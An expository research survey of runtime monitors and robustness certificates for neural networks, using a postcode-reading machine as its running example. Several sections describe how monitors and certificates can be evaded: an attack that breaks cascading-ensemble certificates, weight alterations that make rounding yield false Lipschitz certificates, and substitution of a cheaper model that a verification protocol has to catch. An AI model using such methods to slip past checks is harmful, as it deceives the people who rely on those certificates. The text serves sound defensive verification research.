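Aceto and colleagues prove that a monitor can be sound and complete for both satisfaction and violation only if the property is trivial, meaning that every run satisfies it or every run violates it. Suppose a monitor is sound and complete in both senses for P, and consider the empty trace, the run of a system that stops before it does anything. If the empty trace satisfies P, the monitor must accept it before any event has occurred. The monitor can't withdraw this verdict, so it also accepts every continuation of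 the empty trace, and every trace is such a continuation. Since the monitor is sound, every trace satisfies P. If the empty trace violates P, the same steps show that every trace violates P.

The proof assumes that a run can stop at any moment without a signal. If every run goes on forever, the empty trace is not a run and the first step fails. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) shows that some non-trivial properties then have sound and complete monitors. For "the first token is a digit", for example, the monitor waits for the first token, which must come, and then decides. Assuming that runs go on forever doesn't help with the password, which could still appear after any number of tokens.

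If all traces are finite and the monitor can observe where they end, it can decide every property at that point. A language model's end token marks the end of a reply, so a monitor can then pass the reply as free of the password. But a user who receives the tokens one at a time has already read the reply by then. A service must hold back the whole reply to get a reliable pass before releasing any text. The pass also covers only that reply, and the next one might contain the password.

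Some properties allow neither kind of completeness. For "failure never occurs and success is eventually reached", a monitor can reject a run once a failure occurs. But it can't reject a run that never fails and never succeeds, and it can't accept a run that has succeeded, because a failure may follow. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives a more familiar example, "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A monitor can't reject a run while a request is waiting, because the grant may still come, and it can't accept a run after a grant, because a later request may never be granted.

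Amara and colleagues extend the theory to properties with time limits. If each request must be granted within 5 time units, a monitor can reject the run as soon as a request has waited longer than that, so it can detect every violation. A designer can often make a requirement checkable by replacing "eventually" with a time limit.

These limits apply to monitors that use only observed events. The Lipschitz check can still issue reliable passes because it also uses the network's weights, through L, to support conclusions about images that never arrived. A monitor with enough information about a system to over-approximate its future states can likewise support conclusions about the next few seconds of a run.

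### Three uses of "sound"

In network verification, a pass from a sound analysis is reliable. In runtime verification, both verdicts of a sound monitor are reliable, but the monitor may give neither. Researchers also use "sound" in a weaker sense for activation monitors, which compare the values of a network's neurons with values recorded from the training data.

| Setting | What "sound" promises | What the user can rely on | What can still go wrong |
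|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | The computed set contains every possible output | a pass | false alarms |
| Runtime verification | No verdict is wrong | any verdict the monitor gives | no verdict |
| Activation monitors | The recorded region contains the training data's neuron values | no alarm on the training data | misses, and false alarms on new data |

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) presents an activation monitor that detects novel inputs, which belong to none of the classes a network learned. If someone writes the letter B in the postcode field, a post office network trained to read digits must still answer with a digit, perhaps 8. The monitor should replace that answer with "do not know".

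The monitor records the outputs of a layer near the end of the network for each training input that the network classifies correctly. It divides each class's records into clusters and stores the smallest and largest value of each neuron in each cluster, which together define a box. At run time, the monitor accepts the network's answer if the new input's neuron values lie inside any box for the predicted class, and otherwise raises a warning. Each box for d neurons requires 2d stored numbers and at most 2d comparisons, so the monitor adds very little work.

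In their small example with two neurons, four training inputs of one class produce the values (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box enclosing these points runs from 0.3 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. A new input with values (0.2, 0.4) triggers a warning. An input with values (0.3, 0.51) triggers no warning, although no training input produced that combination.

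The monitor never rejects an input used to build its box, because the box contains that input's values. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that if the box has *converged*, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge it, then any input that triggers a warning does not belong to the predicted class. But nobody can confirm convergence from a finite training set, since the next customer's handwriting might enlarge the box. Without convergence, neither a warning nor an acceptance is certain to be correct for a new input.

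Even with a converged box, the monitor can miss novel inputs. A letter B whose neuron values fall inside a box for 8 will pass as an 8. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running another novelty detector alongside the monitor. The guarantee also doesn't protect against images designed to produce values inside the box.

Over-approximation prevents misses in verification but allows them in activation monitoring, because the two methods over-approximate different things. A verifier encloses the network's possible outputs, so a larger enclosure can only cause more alarms. An activation monitor encloses the normal values and checks that the new value lies inside, so a larger enclosure can only cause more passes. To make passes reliable, the monitor would need a region that contains *only* acceptable values, and recorded examples can't establish whether the values between them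 are acceptable.

A box that fits the training data closely can raise false alarms, because a slight change to a training image can push a neuron just outside its recorded range. Cheng (2021), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, describes such false alarms as an obstacle to adoption. His method computes sound worst-case estimates of the neuron values under small perturbations, using the kind of reasoning behind interval analysis, and builds the monitor from them. The resulting region covers the neighbourhoods of the training inputs as well as the inputs themselves. This strengthens the guarantee against false alarms, but because the region is larger, the monitor may also miss more inputs that should raise an alarm.

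Recent work has moved from a single yes-or-no box towards scores. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) record ranges across several layers, including convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. For each filter, they store the ranges of its smallest response, its largest response and the fraction of positions where it is active. In one version, an input's score is the smallest number of ranges it falls outside in any box of the predicted class, so an input inside one of those boxes scores 0.

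The user then chooses how high a score must be to raise an alarm. A threshold of 0 gives the same rule as the original box monitor. Raising the threshold still guarantees no alarms on the training data and reduces false alarms on new data, but it also lets more novel inputs pass. Yahiaoui and colleagues report that the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images well on standard benchmarks. These results show average performance on those images and don't rule out a miss on any particular input. *RangeAD* (2026) describes a related method, tested mainly on tabular data, which checks each neuron against an interval learned from clean examples.

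### Combining checks of one network

A verifier can use an upper and a lower bound on the same risk together. The output passes if the upper bound is acceptable and fails if the lower bound is too high. Otherwise it is undecided, and a slower exact check can settle the question. If the upper bound ever falls below the lower bound, at least one of the two programs that compute them has a fault.

In *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, Mangal and Păsăreanu (2022) run up to three checks in sequence. The first is Leino and colleagues' Lipschitz check, which is fast but can only prove robustness. If it fails, they run an attack, which is also fast but can only disprove robustness. If the attack fails too, they use Marabou, a verifier that solves the network's equations as a system of constraints and can take far longer.

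The cascade was tested on a small MNIST classifier and on a network that estimates a driver's alertness from measurements such as lane position, eye movement and heart rate. The alertness network is meant for a car that sometimes returns control to its driver.

| Network and distance | Lipschitz check proves robustness | Attack finds a counterexample | Marabou decides | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
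| Digits, ε = 0.3 | 92.11% | 7.12% | 0.76% | 0.01% |
| Digits, ε = 1.58 | 45.02% | 49.52% | 5.28% | 0.18% |
| Alertness, ε = 0.05 | 54.36% | 35.77% | 8.49% | 1.38% |
| Alertness, ε = 0.15 | 42.19% | 45.68% | 10.90% | 1.23% |

The last column isn't zero, because Marabou accepts only linear constraints and a limit on Euclidean distance is not linear. Mangal and Păsăreanu therefore run it on two boxes. A counterexample in the largest box inside the neighbourhood is also in the neighbourhood, and a proof for the smallest box around the neighbourhood also covers the neighbourhood. The "exact" step is therefore a pair of one-sided checks. For a 784-pixel image and ε = 0.3, the inner box allows each pixel to change by about 0.01, whereas the outer box allows 0.3. An image can easily have a counterexample in the outer box and none in the inner one, which leaves it undecided.

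Mangal and Păsăreanu conclude that a cascade is practical because it rarely needs the slow check. This is clearest for the digits at ε = 0.3, where Marabou had to check only 77 of 10,000 images. For the alertness network, it had to check about one input in ten, which could be too many for a moving car.

Mangal and Păsăreanu also recommend the exact check to avoid unnecessary alarms, but their own figures give little support for this. For the digits, every input that Marabou decided had a counterexample. At ε = 0.3, the Lipschitz check refused 789 images, and the attack and Marabou confirmed 788 of these refusals were correct. For the alertness network at ε = 0.05, Marabou proved robustness for only 0.02% of inputs, about two out of 11,819. The Lipschitz check raised hardly any false alarms in these experiments, perhaps because they trained both networks to suit it.

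The attack also doesn't reduce the clerk's work, since undecided envelopes go to the clerk too. It is useful because it lets the machine skip a slow check that would have returned "not robust" anyway.

The exact check matters more when the bounds are loose. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) combines several sound but inexact verifiers, starting with the one that needs the least computation, and certifies an input as soon as any of them succeeds. This is sound because every verifier gives an upper bound on the same quantity, the largest lead a wrong class can have over the correct one in a given network. If any of these bounds is below zero, the true value is too.

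In their MNIST example, the more precise of two verifiers certified 22% of inputs in 156 minutes. Running the cheaper one first raised this to 36% and cut the time to 72 minutes. In principle, adding a looser verifier shouldn't increase the number of certificates, but in practice the precise verifier failed to finish its calculation on some inputs that the cheaper one could certify. Maleki and colleagues put the largest share that any sound verifier could certify at 48%, so up to 12% of inputs may have been false alarms even for the combination. (They call these cases "false negatives", because they count a proof of robustness as a positive result.)

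### Cascades over different networks

The post office might want to replace the clerk with a second network. The machine would use network A's answer if it passes A's check, and otherwise try network B and use its answer if it passes B's check. Since both checks are sound, it seems natural to treat an answer that passes either one as certified.

Researchers have used such cascading ensembles to raise the share of inputs that get a correct and certified answer. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2022) proved that the combined certificate is unsound even when every network's own certificate is sound.

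An example with two postcode readers, A and B, shows the problem. Both have L = 10, and ε is 0.3, so an answer passes only if its margin is above 3.0. For the received image, A scores 1 above 7 by a margin of 2.9, so its answer fails the check. B scores 7 highest, with a margin of 3.6, so its answer passes. The machine returns 7 and marks it as certified.

If the image changes by a distance of 0.1, each margin can change by up to 1.0, so A's margin for 1 may rise to 3.1, which passes. Because the machine tries A first, it then returns 1. The two images are well within 0.3 of each other but receive different answers, so the certificate for the first image was false.

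B's certificate was true. B still classifies the second image as a 7, since its margin must be at least 2.6, but the machine no longer uses B for that image. The error is to treat a guarantee about B's answers as a guarantee about the machine's answers, when the machine can switch networks between images. In the cascade of verifiers, by contrast, the same network answers for every image, and only the method of proof changes.

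Mangal and colleagues also built an attack that exploits this switch. It looks for networks whose answers differ from the ensemble's, as A's does here, and searches for a nearby image where one of them passes its check and no earlier network does. It also targets the last network in the sequence, because the ensemble uses that network's answer when no check passes.

On published ensembles for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack found a counterexample for up to 88% of the inputs on which an ensemble was supposedly both correct and certified. One ensemble had a claimed certified accuracy of 97% but an accuracy of 11% under attack. In nearly all the experiments, the ensemble's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best single network. Adding networks had therefore usually made the system less robust while raising its reported score.

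Voting avoids the problem. Suppose three networks vote and two give certified answers of 7. Both must still answer 7 for every image within ε, so 7 keeps its majority whatever the third network does. Mangal and colleagues prove that a weighted form of voting is sound. However, voting helps only if the networks are similar enough to agree on most inputs and different enough to correct one another. Mangal and colleagues leave open how to train such networks.

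### False alarms in use

A common objection to sound checks is that people will switch them off if they raise too many false alarms. Suppose the post office handles 100,000 envelopes a day, a prankster has altered ten of them, and the check refuses 2% of the rest. The refused envelopes that reach the clerk then include about 2,000 ordinary ones and at most ten altered ones. At most about one refusal in 200 involves tampering, and a clerk who knows this may stop looking carefully.

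How serious this is depends on the fallback. Reading 2,000 envelopes by hand is a modest amount of work for a large post office. The problem is more serious when a car hands control to its driver at every alarm, and Mangal and Păsăreanu call such fail-safes highly undesirable for autonomous systems.

Many of these alarms are technically correct, though. At ε = 0.05, the alertness network failed the Lipschitz check on 45.64% of inputs, and later checks found genuine counterexamples for nearly all of them, so a more precise check would have refused almost as many. A driver could reasonably consider an alarm unnecessary when nobody has tampered with the sensors, but the network's answer is still fragile. Avoiding such alarms requires a more robust network or a less demanding property.

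A tighter bound or an exact check can remove false alarms without giving up the guarantee. Relaxing the threshold loses the original guarantee, but the Lipschitz check still gives one for a smaller distance. If the post office accepts margins above 2.7 instead of 3.0, with L still equal to 10, every pass is a valid certificate for ε = 0.27. An operator under pressure to reduce alarms can therefore choose a smaller distance and state it openly, which is much better than nominally keeping the check at 0.3 and teaching the clerk to ignore the alarms.

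## Measured deviation between the network analysed and the network that runs

The certificates described so far apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers. The network in the sorting machine uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits, so it rounds after almost every multiplication and addition. A certificate that is true of the analysed network can therefore be false of the one in the machine. To rule this out, the post office needs a bound on how far rounding can move the scores, and it can get part of that bound by measurement.

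### Measuring against a reference

A measured divergence is a difference between the actual outputs of a system and a reference. Suppose the sorting machine works in float32, a common 32-bit format, and gives the digit 7 a score of 9.0004. If the same network run in the more precise float64 format gives 9.0001 for the same image, the measured divergence is 0.0003.

The post office would rather know the distance from the exact score, which nobody has computed, and float64 rounds too. But if a proof shows that the float64 score is within 0.00001 of the exact one, then the float32 score is within 0.00031 of it. In general, let s be the system's output, g the reference's output and t the true value. The triangle inequality gives

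‖s − t‖ ≤ ‖s − g‖ + ‖g − t‖.

The first term on the right is the measured divergence. The second is the reference's own error, which we cannot measure without knowing t, so it needs a sound upper bound e. The true deviation is then at most the measured divergence plus e and, by the same reasoning, at least the measured divergence minus e. In the example, it lies between 0.00029 and 0.00031. Without a bound on the reference's error, we can conclude nothing about t from the measurement, because two programs with the same fault can produce the same wrong output.

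A measurement also applies only to the input it was taken on. The network may round quite differently on another image, and local robustness is a claim about every image within ε. Extending the measurement to those images requires another sound bound, such as a limit on how much the measured quantity can change between images.

A Lipschitz constant limits how much the exact network's output can change per unit of change in input. The rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant, because two images that differ only in the last binary digit of one pixel may have scores that differ by a whole rounding step. The change in output per unit of change in input can then be very large, however small the rounding error is.

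### Theoretical and practical soundness

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. Float64 keeps 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only even numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Adding from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, but computing 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ first and then adding 1 gives 1.

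Every neuron in a dense network computes a sum with one term per input, often hundreds of them. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images the machine handles at once. On parallel hardware, it can change from one run to the next. A deployed network may therefore produce different outputs for the same image.

For this reason, Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier rounds. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce in its actual environment.

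Interval analysis is theoretically sound if it rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval also contains the deployed network's result, provided that the analysis adds the terms in the same order as the network. If the order differs, the interval may not contain that result. For example, when summing 1, 1 and 2⁵³, an analysis that adds the ones first gets exactly 2⁵³ + 2 without rounding, so its interval has zero width. A network that starts with 2⁵³ rounds away each 1 and outputs 2⁵³, which is outside the interval.

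A verifier could analyse the order of addition that gives the lowest result, but simple rules don't find that order. For 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25, adding from the largest to the smallest gives 2⁵³ + 6, while adding the small numbers first gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest or highest result is NP-hard. If so, a fast method for long sums is unlikely to exist.

DeepPoly and CROWN have the same weakness, because for a plain sum of constants their linear expressions reduce to interval arithmetic. Some verifiers widen each interval slightly to allow for rounding, but this isn't always enough. If a network adds nine ones to 2⁵³, one at a time, it outputs 2⁵³. A verifier that adds the ones together first gets a lower bound above 2⁵³, even after widening.

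Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on hard cases and found that none was practically sound. They don't propose a practically sound verifier, but they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed and known order of operations.

### A check for the rounded network

These sums are extreme, and rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually tiny compared with its margins. The Lipschitz check is also somewhat conservative, since L·ε usually overstates how far the margin can fall. It was therefore unclear whether rounding could make that check issue a false certificate. Murray shows that it can, and derives a check that accounts for rounding.

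His check keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the effect of rounding separately. Let m(x) be the margin that exact arithmetic would give for the received image x, and let m̂(x) be the margin between the scores that the machine actually computes. Two error bounds connect them. E_centre limits the difference between m̂ and m at x itself, and E_ball limits it at every image x′ within ε of x. Then

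m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball

≥ m(x) − L·ε − E_ball

≥ m̂(x) − E_centre − L·ε − E_ball.

The first line passes from the rounded network to the exact one at x′. The second uses the Lipschitz constant, which is valid only for the exact network, and the third passes back to the rounded network at x. If the last expression is positive, the rounded network still favours the same class at x′. The check is therefore

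m̂(x) − L·ε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0, for every competing class.

Suppose the machine reads a 7 with a margin of 2.0 over its only serious competitor, and L·ε is 1.2. The ordinary Lipschitz check passes the envelope with 0.8 to spare. If the two error bounds add up to 0.9, subtracting them leaves −0.1 and the envelope goes to the clerk. If they add up to 0.1, subtracting them leaves 0.7 and the machine may use the answer. Both totals could be sound for the same network and image, in which case the refusal is a false alarm caused by a loose bound.

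To compute the error bounds, Murray works through the network one layer at a time. Float32 rounding changes an ordinary result by a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, with a tiny extra allowance for results very close to zero. Let D_ℓ be the largest possible distance between the rounded and the exact vector after layer ℓ. It satisfies

D_ℓ = α_ℓ · D_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ.

The factor α_ℓ is the most that the layer can stretch an incoming error, and is only slightly larger than the operator norm of the layer's weights. The term β_ℓ is the new rounding error that the layer adds. It grows with the size of the numbers being rounded, so it depends on an upper limit, which Murray calls a radius, on the length of the vector entering the layer. The received image enters the network unrounded, so D₀ is zero.

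The radius starts at ‖x‖, the length of the image, for a bound on the error at the centre, or at ‖x‖ + ε for a bound over the whole ball. Each layer then multiplies the radius by its operator norm and adds the length of its bias vector.

Each new error is small. In a layer with 784 inputs, each product is rounded at most 784 times on its way into the sum, so its relative error is at most about 784 × 2⁻²⁴, or 0.005%. But the radius may be much larger by the time the calculation reaches a deep layer, and later layers magnify earlier errors.

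The error formulas fail if a number overflows, meaning it becomes too large for the format. Before using each layer's error bound, the certifier checks that no image in the neighbourhood can cause an overflow in that layer. The formulas also give no useful bound when a layer has too many inputs for the precision of the format. Float16 has a relative rounding error of up to 2⁻¹¹, so a layer with 3,072 inputs could in theory have a relative error above 100%. At float16, the certifier passed no images on any of Murray's models.

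Murray's output check also needs the length of the image, which Tobler and colleagues' check does not. Murray's check took 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, so the post office could run it on every envelope.

### Replacing worst cases with measurements

The worst-case calculation assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can and that every rounding error pushes in the same harmful direction. Real runs rarely come close to this, so Murray offers two tighter versions for use before deployment, when the developer can run the network in any format and record whatever helps.

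The first replaces the error bound at the centre. The developer runs the network on x in float32 and again in float64, and compares the two vectors that enter the last layer. Float64 can represent every float32 weight exactly, so both runs use the same network. The triangle inequality gives

deviation at x ≤ ‖ẑ(x) − ẑ⁶⁴(x)‖ + D⁶⁴(x),

where ẑ and ẑ⁶⁴ are the two vectors and D⁶⁴ is the worst-case bound for the float64 run, calculated with the same layer-by-layer formula. Float64's relative error is about half a billion times smaller than float32's, so D⁶⁴ is tiny. It still has to be there, because without it the right-hand side would measure only a disagreement between two inexact runs. Murray calls the result a hybrid bound, since it combines a measurement with a worst-case calculation.

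The error over the ball can't be replaced in the same way, because the developer would have to measure every image in it. Murray instead tightens the radii that the calculation uses. After layer ℓ, the exact vector for any image within ε of x has a length of at most

‖ẑ_ℓ⁶⁴(x)‖ + ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_ℓ‖ · ε + D_ℓ⁶⁴(x).

The first term is the vector's length at x, as computed in the float64 run. The second is the most the vector can change in a ReLU network when the image moves by ε, where ‖W₁‖ is the operator norm of the first layer's weights and the later layers' norms are defined the same way. The third covers rounding in the float64 run.

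Suppose an image has length 10, ε is 0.3, and each of the first three layers has an operator norm of 2 and no biases. The worst-case radius after the third layer is 2³ × 10.3 = 82.4. If the float64 run gives a vector of length 5 there, the measured radius is 5 + 2³ × 0.3 = 7.4, plus a negligible error. The bound on the next layer's new rounding error is then about eleven times smaller. It is still a worst-case bound on rounding for every other image in the ball, because the measurement is used only to limit how large the numbers can be.

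The developer makes all these measurements before deployment. A certificate based on them covers only images within ε of a measured image, and new envelopes will seldom be that close to one. For a new envelope, the post office can use the worst-case check. It could also run the network in float64 on every envelope and apply the tighter bounds, since the mathematics doesn't depend on when the float64 run happens, but Murray proposes the method only for use before deployment.

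### Looking for false certificates

Murray searched for false certificates in the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Tobler and colleagues had trained. A certificate is false if it certifies an image as robust at ε but the float32 network puts another image within ε of it in a different class. He confirmed each pair of images in exact arithmetic.

One search started from a test image, used an attack to cross into another class, and then closed in on the boundary between the two. It stopped after finding 30 false certificates for each network, at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Such small distances don't matter to a post office whose check uses ε = 0.3. But the examples prove that the looseness of L·ε doesn't always cover the rounding, even when the certifier's own calculations are exact and formally verified.

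The other search was closer to what a user would worry about. For every test image certified at the standard distance for its network (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10), it looked for a nearby image with ordinary 8-bit pixels that the network classified differently. It found none. This doesn't prove that no such image exists, but Murray gives a good reason to expect the result. A false certificate requires rounding errors larger than the certified image's spare margin plus the looseness of L·ε, and in normally trained networks these errors are very small.

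Someone who controls the weights can make the errors larger. Murray altered the weights of each network in a way that cost less than two percentage points of accuracy and left the Lipschitz constants unchanged. The same search then found false certificates at the standard distances:

| Network with altered weights | False certificates found | Share of certified test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
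| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss some. The ordinary Lipschitz check cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals, since it does not depend on the size of the rounding errors.

Murray's check certified none of the images for which either search had found a false certificate. On the altered networks it certified nothing at the standard distances, so there it is sound but vacuous. This would still be useful to a post office that had bought such a network, because every envelope would go to the clerk and somebody would ask why.

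### What the rounding allowance costs

The new check subtracts more from the margin than the old one, so it certifies fewer inputs. Murray measured the difference on six networks, which are the three above, two that read handwritten letters and digits from the EMNIST collection, and one, called HIGGS, that classifies particle collisions from 28 measurements each. Each figure is the percentage of test inputs certified as robust.

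| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding | Measured centre | Measured centre and radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.62 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.80 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 30.14 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 78.21 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.59 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 75.80 | 76.24 |

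For the postcode reader, the rounding allowance sends only two or three more envelopes per thousand to the clerk. That is little extra work for a pass that holds for the network running in the machine, even if the network's supplier was dishonest about its weights.

The results are much worse on CIFAR-10, where the worst-case allowance cuts the certified share from 46.12% to 18.90%. Using measured deviations instead raises it to 32.95%, recovering about half of the loss. The worst-case check therefore raised false alarms on at least 1,405 of the 10,000 test images, which failed it despite being robust. The remaining gap of about 13 percentage points may contain more false alarms, since the search for false certificates found none at this distance on the normally trained network.

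The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only 1.16 percentage points, so the size of the network doesn't explain the loss. Murray attributes the difference to the length of the images relative to ε. Rounding errors grow with the length of the image, whereas L·ε grows with ε. A typical CIFAR-10 image is 207 times as long as ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. As a result, the average rounding allowance is slightly larger than the average L·ε on CIFAR-10, but only 8% of the average L·ε on EMNIST.

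Width also has an effect, but a smaller one. When Murray increased the width of the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the worst-case loss grew from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. With measurements, the loss stayed at or below 1.4 points.

A developer can also avoid nearly all of this by running the network in float64. In float64, the check certified the same test inputs as it did under the assumption of exact arithmetic. Float64 takes more memory and usually more time, which may not matter for a small postcode reader but would for a large model.

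The certifier also has to round safely. Tobler and colleagues computed the operator norms in exact fractions, which took many hours for CIFAR-10. Murray runs the same iteration in float64, bounds the rounding error of each step and adds it to the result, so the estimate still never falls below the true norm. This took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network and gave almost identical norms.

### Comparison with ERAN

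Murray knows of only one other public verifier that accounts for the network's rounding and can handle networks of this size: ERAN, developed at ETH Zurich. He compared his certifier with GPUPoly, the part of ERAN that runs DeepPoly on graphics processors. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) report in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* that GPUPoly can prove robustness for a network with 34 layers and a million neurons in about 35 milliseconds, so it can handle much larger networks than those in this comparison.

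GPUPoly has a float32 mode, but it also does its own calculations in float32, and their rounding makes the bounds very wide. Murray therefore also built a more favourable version, which calculates in float64 and adds an allowance for the network's float32 rounding, but only for multiplications. This version undercounts the rounding in additions, so it isn't a sound float32 verifier, and its results favour GPUPoly more than a full accounting would. The table gives the percentage of test images both correctly classified and certified.

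| Network | Lipschitz, exact arithmetic | Lipschitz, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, favourable float32 | GPUPoly, float32 as supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
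| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly certifies more images than Murray's Lipschitz method when rounding is ignored. Once both methods allow for float32 rounding, 77% of the Lipschitz method's certified images remain certified, compared with 7% of GPUPoly's. Murray attributes the difference to where each method applies the allowance. GPUPoly widens every product in a long chain of matrix multiplications, so the allowance accumulates with the network's depth and width. His own check subtracts the allowance once, from the final margin, and the error it covers grows only with the layers' operator norms. His certifier was also at least eleven times faster per image, although it ran on a laptop processor and GPUPoly ran on a data-centre graphics card.

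The two methods certify different neighbourhoods, so their absolute percentages aren't strictly comparable. GPUPoly limits the change in each pixel separately. Murray chose that limit so that GPUPoly's box fits inside his own ball, which made GPUPoly's claim easier to prove. On the other hand, all five networks were trained with a method designed for the Lipschitz check. The share that each method keeps after allowing for rounding is a better guide than the absolute figures because it compares each method with itself. But that share was measured on five small dense networks, so it is weak evidence about the larger convolutional networks GPUPoly was built for.

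### Which executions the proof covers

Does Murray's bound cover every order of addition, when Szász and colleagues found no verifier that does? The written version does. Suppose a neuron adds n products. In any order, each product goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions before it reaches the final sum. It is therefore rounded at most n times, and the error of the whole sum is at most

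((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the absolute values of the products),

again with a tiny allowance for results close to zero. The order doesn't appear in this formula. The propositions of Szász and colleagues concern verifiers that follow one particular order and put an interval around each step, so they don't apply to it.

In their example of adding nine ones and 2⁵³ in float64, the formula allows an error of about 10 on either side of the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 9. This range includes 2⁵³, the result that a verifier using intervals can miss. In their example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the formula allows an error of about 6 around the exact answer of 1, so the range includes both 0 and 1. The second bound is very loose because it has to hold for any order of addition.

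Murray's check also bounds the errors at x and x′ separately, so it holds even if the machine adds in a different order for each image. The same is true of the certificates based on measurements. The measured error must come from the run that produced the margin, and the bound over the ball covers every later run, including another run on the same image.

Müller and colleagues also claim that GPUPoly's bounds hold for every order of addition and every rounding mode. According to Murray's account of the code, GPUPoly moves each product outward by one rounding step and then adds the results with outward rounding. If the products are nine ones and 2⁵³, and GPUPoly adds the ones first, this gives a lower bound of 2⁵³ + 6, but a network can output 2⁵³. The claim is therefore false in general, as Szász and colleagues prove for a similar form of widening. Murray assumes the claim is true, but his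 comparison doesn't depend on it, because a fuller allowance for rounding could only lower GPUPoly's percentages.

The bound covers every order but is still not fully sound in practice, because it assumes that the hardware rounds each operation separately, to the nearest number in a single format. Murray leaves out software that fuses several operations into one, special-purpose hardware routines, and accelerators that mix precisions, all of which are common in large deployments.

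Even the widely used library TensorFlow doesn't meet the assumption, because in float32 it replaces the smallest numbers with zero. Murray instead ran his networks with a simple program of his own, but he also derives error constants that cover TensorFlow's behaviour. In float32 these constants are about 16 million times larger than the originals, but still small enough to have a negligible effect on the bounds.

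The proofs also differ in their level of assurance. Murray checked his theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step, but only for products added in order from first to last. For other orders, the argument relies on a standard textbook result. The Rocq version also omits the constants for TensorFlow.

The certified percentages for the Lipschitz method come from a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which nobody has formally verified. Murray wrote it with the help of generative AI and audited the code for the rounding bounds. On the three image networks from Tobler and colleagues, the program's exact-arithmetic calculations reproduced the results of their verified certifier. This is good evidence for the older, exact-arithmetic code, but not for the newer code that computes the rounding bounds.

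### Checking deviation while the network is in use

A measurement during use can also show whether a company that runs a network for a customer has run the right one. The company might, for example, substitute a smaller model to save money. The customer can't demand exactly the same numbers as on another machine, because honest runs also differ slightly. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) therefore accepts results that agree within a tolerance.

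In Yao and colleagues' protocol, the company commits to a result, and anyone may run the network again and dispute the result within a fixed period. The two sides then narrow the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, whose inputs they agree on. Yao and colleagues tested the protocol on models including Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, where it added 0.3% to the running time when nobody raised a dispute.

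To settle a dispute, the protocol can use a worst-case rounding bound for the disputed operation. For sums, this bound has the same form as Murray's and holds for any order of addition. Yao and colleagues don't carry it from one operation to the next because they consider this impractical for deep networks. A result outside the bound shows that the company did something other than the agreed operation, so an alarm can be trusted. A result inside the bound is inconclusive, since a small deliberate change could also fit. For long sums, Yao and colleagues prefer a tighter bound that holds with a probability of at least 99.93%, which makes an alarm only that reliable.

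Inconclusive cases go to a committee, whose members rerun the operation and compare the results with a threshold based on past measurements. Yao and colleagues set the thresholds by running each model on sample inputs and several types of graphics processor, recording the largest differences between processors for each operation, and tripling them. For language models and similar networks, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds, so the thresholds can detect much smaller changes. They caused no false alarms in honest runs of the models on 1,000 inputs.

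But no proof shows that an honest run on a new input will stay below such a threshold. In Murray's hybrid bound, a proof limits whatever the measurement leaves out. The threshold has only its factor of three to allow for this, so the committee's verdict depends on how well the sample inputs represent the disputed one.

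## Measured likelihood ratios between language models

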